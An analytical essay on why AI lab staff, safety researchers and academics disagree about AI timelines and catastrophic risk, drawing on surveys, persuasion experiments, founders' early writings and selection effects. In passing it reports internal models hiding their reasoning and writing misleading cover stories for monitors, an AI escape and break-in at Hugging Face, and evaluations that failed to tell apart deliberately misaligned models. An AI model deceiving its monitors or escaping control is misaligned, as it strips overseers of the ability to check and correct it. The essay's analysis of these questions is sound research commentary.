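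The Times article also contains evidence that staff were already worried. After Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." The many public statements that followed may show that people became more willing to speak, while their beliefs changed little. The commentator Andrew Curran says attitudes among people he knows at the labs changed in June, a month before the attack. He attributes the change to models becoming more persistent and more capable in internal tests, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. If his impression is right, gradual exposure to these systems had more influence than the attack. The attack would in any case have been weak evidence about private information, because academics could read about it within days.

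The researcher Sam Marks told Fortune (2026) that more senior employees are more concerned. They may see more of what their company is doing, but they have also stayed longest, so the pattern would be equally consistent with less concerned colleagues having left.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who said that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. The sources described models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

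Such reporting shows that the view exists inside the companies and that staff are arguing about it, but not how common it is. Worried employees have more reason to contact a journalist, and some of Mills's sources work outside the two companies, so "many employees" is an estimate by people who weren't in a position to count. "No longer believe" describes a change, but the article gives no earlier measurement to compare with. The split among insiders is more informative, because employees with similar access to the same models can disagree about whether training should continue. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

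### Asking staff whether a model could replace them

In November 2025 Anthropic polled 18 employees who used its coding tool heavily, and none thought that Claude Opus 4.5 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job at the company. In February 2026 it asked 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. After further discussion with some of them, it recorded that none expected the model to become capable of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better software and tools around it.

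The poll on Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, had 18 participants. One thought the model was already a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with participants, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't do that this time. A later, longer survey about Mythos appeared in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, staff gave Mythos almost even odds of managing week-long ambiguous tasks, but most didn't expect it to replace an entry-level colleague completely.

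Eighteen people are too few to measure a trend. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random, one yes among 18 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from almost zero to about 27%. Anthropic also used the answers to help argue that Mythos had not crossed a safety threshold for automating AI research, so the company had a reason to prefer low numbers. Still, most of these people used the strongest available model every day and didn't think it could do a junior colleague's job, even though their chief executive had suggested that AI might surpass Nobel laureates by 2026.

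The Mythos card also shows that first impressions can overstate a model's effect. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled the overall speed of research, because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas at scale. In the first weeks of use, employees claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a method that a human had specified.

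These judgements can change quickly. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 Anthropic had announced that it might soon meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

### How much of this is secret

In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl argue that insiders hold little important private information. According to Willison (2024), in *19th December 2024*, no big lab had by then produced a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4. The three researchers accept that staff know how unreleased models perform, but think this puts insiders at most a few months ahead, because several companies are close to the leading edge and some publish their models. A lead of a few months matters little to a three-year forecast.

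They add that insiders had long hinted at alarming secrets, but that the whistleblowers who eventually came forward had relied mostly on the same speculation as everyone else. They also deny that lab staff are more skilled. Universities have just as much technical expertise, and extending a trend line doesn't require much of it. Business and social conditions, which engineers tend to neglect, affect the result at least as much.

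This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. It depends on companies releasing their best models soon after training them, and in 2026 both leading labs held some back. Mills's sources say that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies' disclosures of how much research they have automated are voluntary and sporadic, and that each company uses its own measures. On the other hand, a great deal has become public, including system cards, incident reports and now part of OpenAI's loss curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for sharing the curve even though doing so hurt it, which implies that outsiders now have figures that were valuable private information.

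A lead of a few months could still produce a noticeable difference in timelines. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, about 15 months apart, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier, or roughly ten years per year of public progress. Between October 2023 and December 2024 it moved five years earlier, or about four per year. If lab staff respond to internal models as other researchers responded to public ones, a six-month lead would put their 50% date two to five years earlier. This calculation is crude, because a period of slow progress, such as 2016 to 2022, would give a much smaller number. It suggests early access could explain a modest gap but not one of 20 years.

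If early access fully explained the disagreement, academics would reach the labs' present views a few months later, once they had used the same models. Any gap that remained would have another cause, such as selection, incentives or different interpretations of the same evidence. The most direct test of the private-information argument is whether insiders' past forecasts were more accurate than other people's.

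### When experience misleads

Even people who use a system every day can misjudge it. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

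The developers in METR's first trial weren't lab staff, and they used the tools of early 2025. METR began a follow-up with more developers in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Returning developers took about 18% less time when they could use AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR doesn't consider the results reliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial probably missed much of the work where AI helps most. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026.

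The 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust an employee's feeling that AI has transformed the job, but the error it measured is too small to rule out every such claim. The developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (119 divided by 80). If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. We don't know whether their error is similar, and someone running many coding agents at once may find it harder to judge their own speed than someone using one assistant. The follow-up also implies that once lab staff refuse to work without AI, researchers can no longer measure how productive they would be without it.

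### Capability and catastrophe

An engineer who asks a model to fix a bug learns within minutes whether it succeeded, and can repeat the test many times. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so hands-on work provides no such feedback about the risk of one. Someone who sees a model misbehave in a test must still judge whether safeguards would fail and whether the damage would be permanent.

Two researchers can read the same internal reports of an incident and draw different conclusions about risk. Suppose both start by putting the risk of catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. One thinks an escape like the Hugging Face attack is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, so she doubles her odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. The other thinks careless testing would make such an escape equally likely at this stage in either world, so he stays at 10%. They disagree about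 how often safe worlds produce alarming accidents, which neither can look up at work.

This is probably why insiders disagree about whether the problems are fixable. Those who think they are can point out that engineers have repeatedly found and corrected bad behaviour in earlier models. One researcher told Mills that current safety methods would stop working once models became smart enough to deceive the people who check them. If that is right, past corrections are little reassurance, because they all involved models that people could still check.

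Safety tests may also become less informative. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. If a safe model and a dangerous one are equally likely to pass a test, a pass gives no reason to change a risk estimate. Someone who runs such tests every day would learn little from them about how dangerous the model is.

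The surveys of published researchers only partly fit the idea that exposure to AI systems affects timelines more than risk estimates. Between 2022 and 2023, timelines shortened sharply while the median risk estimate stayed the same. From then to December 2024, timelines shortened much less, but the median risk estimate doubled. Respondents had seen better models by then, but had also heard another 14 months of public argument about AI risk.

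## Whether arguments and colleagues change researchers' minds

Exposure to arguments and colleagues could explain why safety practitioners at non-profits, who see little of the labs' internal work, often express views similar to those of safety practitioners at the labs. Researchers have tested whether arguments change minds in studies ranging from a five-minute reading to a months-long debate. People new to the subject sometimes changed their minds, but people who already had a considered opinion mostly didn't.

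### Who knows the arguments

Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students and the fellows of a safety programme. From the 111 responses he concluded that experts hold one of two views. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe is overstated, and that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. They also want AGI sooner. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

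Field identified these views by looking for pairs of beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25. These correlations show which answers tend to go together, but they don't divide the 111 people into two camps. At least 20% agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them, since 43% agreed with the first statement and 77% with the second.

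He also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The share was 58% for scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 63% for instrumental convergence, and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed. The abstract's claim that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence is wrong, because 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and another 16% knew a little. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialist terms from their own field, and 41% didn't know Markov random fields, a type of statistical model.

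About half of the respondents (51%) expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Since 63% didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", at least 14% of respondents expected these drives without knowing the term.

Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field calls the general link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but a correlation of this size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference looks larger for scalable oversight, but only about 25 respondents knew that topic well. Of these, 15% (about four people) thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

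Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the literature. That is possible, but people may also read about the subject because they already worry about it, or have a job that produces both the knowledge and the worry. The safety researchers in the sample use the literature's vocabulary at work, and a handful of worried ones can produce much of a correlation this weak. To show that learning causes concern, we would need the same people's opinions before and after they learned about the subject.

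### What a reading, an interview or a talk can do

Field's experiment with the four passages was a test of this kind. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. One group read a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and responded much as the readers of the Wired article did. Some respondents complained that their passage just extended a trend line. Readers found an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, most convincing.

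Field takes the lack of movement as a sign that experts have coherent, durable worldviews. However, only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. With so few people, an effect would probably have had to exceed half a point on the five-point scale to be detectable. The experiment can therefore rule out a large change of mind after five minutes, but not a modest one.

*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports on interviews that Vael Gates held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Almost all of them had submitted papers to leading conferences. In conversations of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented arguments about the risks of advanced AI, including the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 called this argument valid.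 Only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Just under two thirds of those who had heard of it accepted the argument, compared with a little over half of those who hadn't, so unfamiliarity explained only a small part of the disagreement in this group.

Five to six months later Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. This is a high rate for one conversation, and the best evidence that arguments can influence working researchers. But Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved, and had no comparison group. Researchers who had rejected the alignment argument reported a lasting effect more often than those who had accepted it. None of the 13 people who had said in the interview that they might be interested in working on alignment later reported doing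 something new at work.

At a public event at Harvard, people who had heard less about AI risk were more likely to raise their risk estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares answers from 89 people before and after a talk by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and a discussion in which the host raised counterarguments. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate, nobody lowered it, and the average rose by 12 percentage points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised it and the average rose by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

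The 12-point rise is close to the 15-point gap between published researchers and safety leaders, but we shouldn't expect academics to move as far. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they answered the second survey minutes after hearing Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study. Even in this sympathetic audience, people who knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates before the talk as people who didn't.

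### Months of paid argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a much longer exchange would bring people's views closer together. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on global threats, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics, to forecast these dangers over four months. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the four-stage tournament rewarded accuracy and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers also offered cash prizes to teams. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports that participants exchanged millions of words but hardly converged, and that they disagreed most about AI.

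Perhaps the participants hadn't tried hard enough or had misunderstood each other. To find out, the institute ran a smaller, eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned group. Both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

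At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The gap shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Arguments don't explain all of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

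Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The groups also agreed about more than their estimates suggest. The median participant in each group thought there was about a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a severely bad outcome from AI at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, whereas the concerned group expected this in 2045. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, so another one is unlikely to change their minds.

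Participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to about 21.5. The sceptics said they would respond to a real demonstration, so exposure to systems might change their minds where arguments had not. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 resembles what they had in mind, and it would be worth asking the same 11 people again.

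Small shifts in belief are normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with an opponent. Asked whether anyone's beliefs had changed, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

These projects weaken the claim that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the case properly. They provide less evidence about how safety practitioners came to worry, because the institute chose participants for their strong disagreement in 2023, which left out most of the people whom an argument could have persuaded. A student who has never considered the question, for example, is in a very different position from a superforecaster with a settled view.

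I suspect arguments have most of their effect early, and on people already inclined to accept them. Suppose a hundred students read the same essay, ten are persuaded, and those ten go into AI safety. The essay changed their minds, so this is an effect of exposure. But asking the other ninety to read it again wouldn't close the gap in views, because the two groups responded differently to the same argument.

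### Colleagues

Participants in the 2023 project said that one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their peers had changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute offers two explanations. People may adopt their peers' views to keep the peers' approval, which psychologists call normative influence. Or they may assume that people they trust have seen new evidence, which is informational influence. The institute thinks informational influence is more likely, but it can't separate the two with its data.

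Researchers can reasonably treat a colleague's opinion as evidence, but they can easily count the same evidence several times. Suppose a new employee puts the risk at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and then meets five worried colleagues. If each colleague had reached that view independently, and each opinion deserved to double the odds, the odds would rise to 32 to 9, or 78%. If all five had adopted the view of the same respected researcher, their views would count as one opinion, and the estimate should rise only to 18%. The employee can't easily tell which is true, and the colleagues may not know either.

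For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Four thought that people in the field don't think independently enough, and some of them complained that the field relies on a few leading thinkers. One interviewee suspected that many people defer to others without realising it. Eight called the field too insular.

Shared offices probably encourage this, because much of what people in the field think is never published. McLean began the project partly because many opinions existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at labs and coworking spaces. Newcomers have to join those conversations to learn these opinions, and will then hear them from friends. Group chats probably have a similar effect. The Anthropic employee's message after Coxon's resignation suggests that colleagues had discussed their worries for some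 time before the public heard them.

Two of McLean's interviewees also objected to jargon such as "x-risk" (existential risk), which they said puts off outsiders. Few people outside the AI safety community use a phrase like "coherent extrapolated volition", so asking whether someone knows it partly measures whom they talk to. The link between knowledge and concern in Field's results may therefore reflect the influence of friends as much as that of arguments.

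People who share offices and use the same terms still disagree. In interviews, McLean found more opposition to standard views than expected. Seven interviewees accepted the misaligned AI takeover story to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Nine thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract theoretical arguments. Nobody from MIRI was available, and everyone interviewed was at least somewhat convinced that AI poses an existential risk. The interviews therefore show disagreement about how a catastrophe would happen among people who already agreed that one was possible.

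### Arguments that have gone through selection themselves

The forecaster Nuño Sempere has argued that selection affects arguments as well as people. A small, clever community has spent years looking for convincing reasons to think AI is dangerous, and nobody has put comparable effort into finding reasons to think it isn't. Someone new to the subject will therefore find the case for danger more impressive than the case against it, even if neither is closer to the truth.

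A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a reader can judge only whether an argument feels persuasive, and that each attempt to write one succeeds 10% of the time if AI is dangerous and 2% of the time if it isn't. If someone makes a single attempt and it is persuasive, the reader should multiply the odds of danger by 5, which raises an estimate of 10% to 36%. But if a community makes 100 independent attempts and shows the reader the best one, the chance that it will be persuasive is:

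1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 100% if AI is dangerous

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% if it isn't

The reader should then multiply the odds by only about 1.15, which raises the estimate from 10% to 11%. The argument is equally persuasive in both cases, but in the second it provides almost no evidence.

People can also come to overstate what an argument shows as they repeat it. One reader who agreed with Sempere mentioned the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence could in principle have almost any goal. The reader's impression was that many effective altruists thought it showed that AI will very probably have bad goals, when it shows only that this is possible.

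The most important reply is that readers can check an argument's reasoning instead of relying on how persuasive it feels. If they can check every step, it doesn't matter how many failed drafts came before it. Readers can do this for a mathematical proof, but the case for AI catastrophe depends on judgements about future systems that nobody can fully check, so the reply only partly succeeds. The number of attempts also matters less for timelines than for risk estimates, because timelines rest more on measured trends.

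Sceptics have also done more work than Sempere's claim implies. The 11 in the 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours each on the subject, and some of the harshest criticism in McLean's interviews came from people who work on safety. AI companies have the money and incentive to produce good rebuttals. But 11 people working for eight weeks is very little compared with a community that has worked on the question for years, and a company that wants to dismiss a danger can often ignore it instead of writing a rebuttal. I think Sempere is right that the imbalance exists, and that it should make people less confident if they were persuaded mainly by how compelling the arguments felt.

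## What the founders of the labs believed before they built anything

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI wrote about powerful AI before they had trained a large model, and in some cases before anyone had. Their dated posts and emails show that most of them feared a catastrophe before they had any experience of training at scale. Several became convinced only later, while working at a lab, that progress depended on enormous amounts of computing power.

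### DeepMind

When Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, he had been predicting for about ten years that human-level AI would arrive in 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) turned this prediction into a probability distribution. The most likely year was still 2025, but the average was 2028 because he gave some weight to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

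He argued partly from hardware trends. He plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years and expected about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030, so computing power would soon stop being the obstacle. The rest of his argument came from neuroscience. The brain appeared to use reinforcement learning, in which a learner adjusts its behaviour to get more reward, and computer scientists already had algorithms for this. He guessed that within ten years other methods would be able to do what the cortex does, which he considered the hardest part. The closest he came to evidence from large-scale training was a paper reporting that graphics cards trained one type of neural network about 100 times faster than ordinary processors.

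In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be so confident when equally well-informed people disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI gave similar dates, but that there was "quite likely a selection bias" in whom he asked and in who studied both subjects. He also wrote that most AGI researchers he knew avoided the term in their papers for fear that academic colleagues would call them cranks. If so, the papers of the time made his view look rarer than it was.

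Legg was much less precise about danger. In 2011 he called AI his number one risk for the century. When an interviewer asked how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction soon after it reached human level, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

In the same interview, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In 2023 he still gave 50% by 2028, according to International Business Times UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*. Keeping the same number should have required new evidence. If we spread his probability evenly between 2018 and 2028, his original forecast gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2023. When it hadn't arrived by then, the chance of its arriving by 2028 should have fallen to 20/70, or about 29%. Getting from there back to 50% means multiplying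 the odds by 2.5. Either Legg saw something in those twelve years, quite possibly at DeepMind, that made him more confident, or he repeated an old number without recalculating it.

Shane Legg's interest in safety also came before DeepMind. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes his proposal for an organisation that would back several AGI teams, as a venture-capital firm does, and drop those that made no progress. He thought that relying on a single project with a provably correct design, which he took to be the approach of the institute now called MIRI, would almost certainly fail. When Google bought DeepMind for $400 million in 2014, DeepMind made Google promise to set up an AI ethics board, according to *What is superintelligence?* (2016).

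### OpenAI

Sam Altman was running the start-up investor Y Combinator in February 2015 when he wrote, in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He conceded that most people in the field thought it was many years away, and that researchers had made little progress in 40 years on the parts that seemed hardest, such as learning and creativity.

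Sam Altman's reasons for worrying about AI came mainly from argument. He recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and reasoned that a system with almost any goal might wipe us out because it could use the resources we depend on. The main experience he cited was learning, as a student in Stanford's AI lab, that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted. He held this belief before OpenAI existed, so with respect to the company it is a clear case of selection, though it also looks like the result of exposure to Bostrom's argument.

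Altman thought it hard to have a strong opinion on whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away, and in the sequel, reproduced in *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, he wrote that they were probably still decades off. He was very worried about a danger he thought was probably distant, whereas Legg had a short timeline but wouldn't commit himself on risk.

Many of the emails OpenAI's founders sent each other are public because Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and left its board in 2018, sued it in 2024. The *OpenAI email archives* compiles them by date. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had filed too late and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The verdict therefore didn't settle whether the founders had been sincere about their mission.

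On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In November Musk told Altman that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). OpenAI announced its founding the following month.

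These emails are better evidence of sincere belief than the announcement, because Musk told Altman that the announcement's whole point was to attract talent. But Altman was asking for money from a man who already feared AI, and lawyers on each side chose exhibits that helped their case. Altman's blog post is less likely to have been a pitch to Musk, since he published it three months before the email asking for money.

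Leaders of the rival labs shared the fear but disagreed about what to do. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) compared OpenAI's plan to distribute AI widely with sending every household instructions for building an atomic bomb. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, sent Musk a link to that essay and called the plan dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and leading scientist, replied to his colleagues that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI.

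### What the founders learned on the job

The belief that AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of computing power came later. OpenAI says it realised this in 2017, when building an AI to play the video game Dota took far more computing power than it had expected. In July of that year Sutskever wrote to Musk and to Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that neural networks had always been the right idea and had only needed faster hardware. He had more reason than most to believe this, because he had helped create the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom.

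The same email is a reason to doubt that private experience explains the founders' earlier views. Sutskever wrote that until very recently nobody could combine many graphics processors to run a single experiment faster, so universities had the same "effective compute" as companies. When Legg and Altman published their posts, academics could have run much the same experiments as anyone in industry. Most of them still didn't share the founders' fears, so different arguments, temperaments or judgements explain the original disagreement better than unequal access does.

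Progress also led some founders to take an existing belief more seriously. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk and Altman that they had not properly considered what success would mean, because doing so had seemed "so hubristic". They compared their own carelessness with that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

Anthropic's founders had far more experience before they started their company. Dario Amodei had led a speech-recognition project at the Chinese company Baidu, whose 2015 paper showed errors falling steadily as the training data grew. In 2016 he was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which dealt with accidents such as a system finding a harmful shortcut to its reward. In 2018, at OpenAI, he and Danny Hernandez calculated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled about every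 three and a half months since 2012. In 2020 he and several future co-founders published scaling laws describing how a language model's loss falls with more parameters, data and computing power. They also worked on GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues the following year. KTVU's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* says seven former OpenAI leaders founded the company. *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023, argued that AI might have as much impact as the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. It cited the scaling laws as a reason to expect rapid progress, but it treated the difficulty of making AI safe as an open question and planned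 for both easy and nearly impossible cases. So Anthropic's founders had strong evidence from their own work for their view of progress, but much weaker evidence for their view of danger.

### Labs that began without the belief

If access to large-scale computing and high pay were enough to make people fear AI, staff should have come to fear it at every company that offered both. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's own research group, had about 100,000 graphics processors and that Facebook AI Research (FAIR) had 15,000 to 20,000. Brockman recorded in February 2016 that FAIR had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year, while OpenAI was paying its founding team a salary of $275,000 plus some Y Combinator stock.

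The leaders of Facebook and Google did not share the fear of an AI disaster. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that warnings about AI seemed "farfetched" and that disease and violence were much likelier to cause disasters. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI lab, FAIR, has kept to a similar view. Google's co-founder Larry Page expected very powerful machines and welcomed them. According to a New York Times account quoted beneath the *OpenAI email archives*, Page imagined people merging with AI and called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans. Musk has said that OpenAI exists because of conversations like this. Page's case shows that someone can expect superintelligence without expecting disaster, even after hearing the opposing argument from a friend.

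Meta changed course in 2025. In June Zuckerberg put the company's AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. He also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with very large pay packages. In July he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, and in November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start his own company.

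Zuckerberg's public view of how close powerful AI was had moved towards that of the rival labs, but all three explanations fit the change. He had seen much better models by then. He also needed to persuade expensive recruits and investors that the project was worthwhile. And believers had arrived from other labs, while Meta's best-known sceptic had left. In his letter he acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, but he didn't predict a catastrophe. Some Meta employees did sign the July 2026 petition for tools to slow AI development, though it is unclear how many of them had arrived since the reorganisation.

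The comparison is evidence against the simplest exposure and incentive explanations, in which money and large computers alone make people worry about AI. It can't show much more, because it covers only a handful of labs, which differed in many ways besides their founders' beliefs. An advertising company, for example, had its own reasons to describe AI as harmless. Researchers also chose between the labs, as Zaremba did when he turned down the much larger offer and co-founded OpenAI. If people who took AGI seriously tended to do the same, the scepticism at FAIR partly reflects who stayed there, and is little evidence of how working there affected anyone's opinion. The quotations also come mostly from leaders, since nobody seems to have surveyed FAIR's researchers about AI risk before the reorganisation.

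### Foresight or bias

A defender of the founders could agree that their beliefs came before their work but argue that this doesn't count against them. Legg expected faster computers and learning algorithms to make AGI feasible when few academics would discuss it. Sutskever bet on scale before language models had shown what it could do. An early belief that events later confirm is a successful prediction, and labs may have selected for good judgement by bringing together people who made it. In surveys after ChatGPT, published researchers moved their dates closer to the founders'.

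Judging the founders' foresight requires a complete list of their predictions, including the failures. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever expected that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem, consistently win programming competitions and produce convincing chatbots. Only the chatbots came close to arriving on time. He also saw a real chance of AGI within about six to eight years. In February 2016, Musk thought the probability of DeepMind building a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. In December 2018, about 18 months before OpenAI released GPT-3, he put its chance of remaining relevant beside Google without drastic changes at "0%. Not 1%". OpenAI did change drastically, by raising billions, so that forecast is hard to judge.

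We also hear about Legg and Sutskever because their approach worked. Most people who were equally sure of a different approach in 2009 didn't end up running famous companies, so a history of successful founders will overstate how reliable early conviction is. The founders also raised the money that made large models possible, which helped their timelines come true. But money could not have made larger models more capable if the idea had been wrong, so the success of scaling is still evidence in their favour.

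That success supports the claim that more computing power and data would produce much more capable systems. Whether this will lead to AI that outperforms people at everything is still open. The claim about catastrophe has had no comparable test. The break-in at Hugging Face bears out Altman's point that programs reach their goals in unexpected ways, but it doesn't show that this would lead to the extinction he feared. Legg's 5% to 50% covers most of the range over which lab staff, safety practitioners and academics still disagree.

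## How people enter, stay in and leave these jobs

Most lab staff joined long after the founding, through applications, interviews and fellowships, and many have since left. Selection can explain what these people believe only if their beliefs affected who applied, was hired, was promoted or stayed. AI Impacts tried to measure the effect of beliefs on entry with a small dataset. The evidence for the later stages is mostly testimony.

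### Who enters the field

AI Impacts based its case for selection on a collection of public predictions that MIRI had assembled. In *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, it divided the people who made them into four groups, and converted each statement into the first year in which the person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. These are the results for predictions made since 2000:

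| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI 18 years earlier than the median AI researcher in another area. The gap was only about five years between the earliest forecasts in the two groups, but at least 60 years between the latest. So the AGI group had few people who expected human-level AI very late. Selection would produce this pattern, because someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to spend a career on it.

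AI Impacts argues that optimists are more likely to enter the field. If so, the field's experts will predict earlier dates than randomly chosen people who were equally well informed. This applies only to forecasts based on personal judgement, but AI Impacts thought most AI forecasts were.

Most of the bias should be in the smaller group. Suppose AGI researchers are a tenth of all AI researchers, everyone is equally well informed, and selection only sorted them by optimism. The two groups' deviations from the field's average, weighted by group size, must then cancel out. If we treat the medians, which are 18 years apart, as averages, the AGI researchers' dates are about 16 years too early (0.9 × 18) and everyone else's are about two years too late (0.1 × 18).

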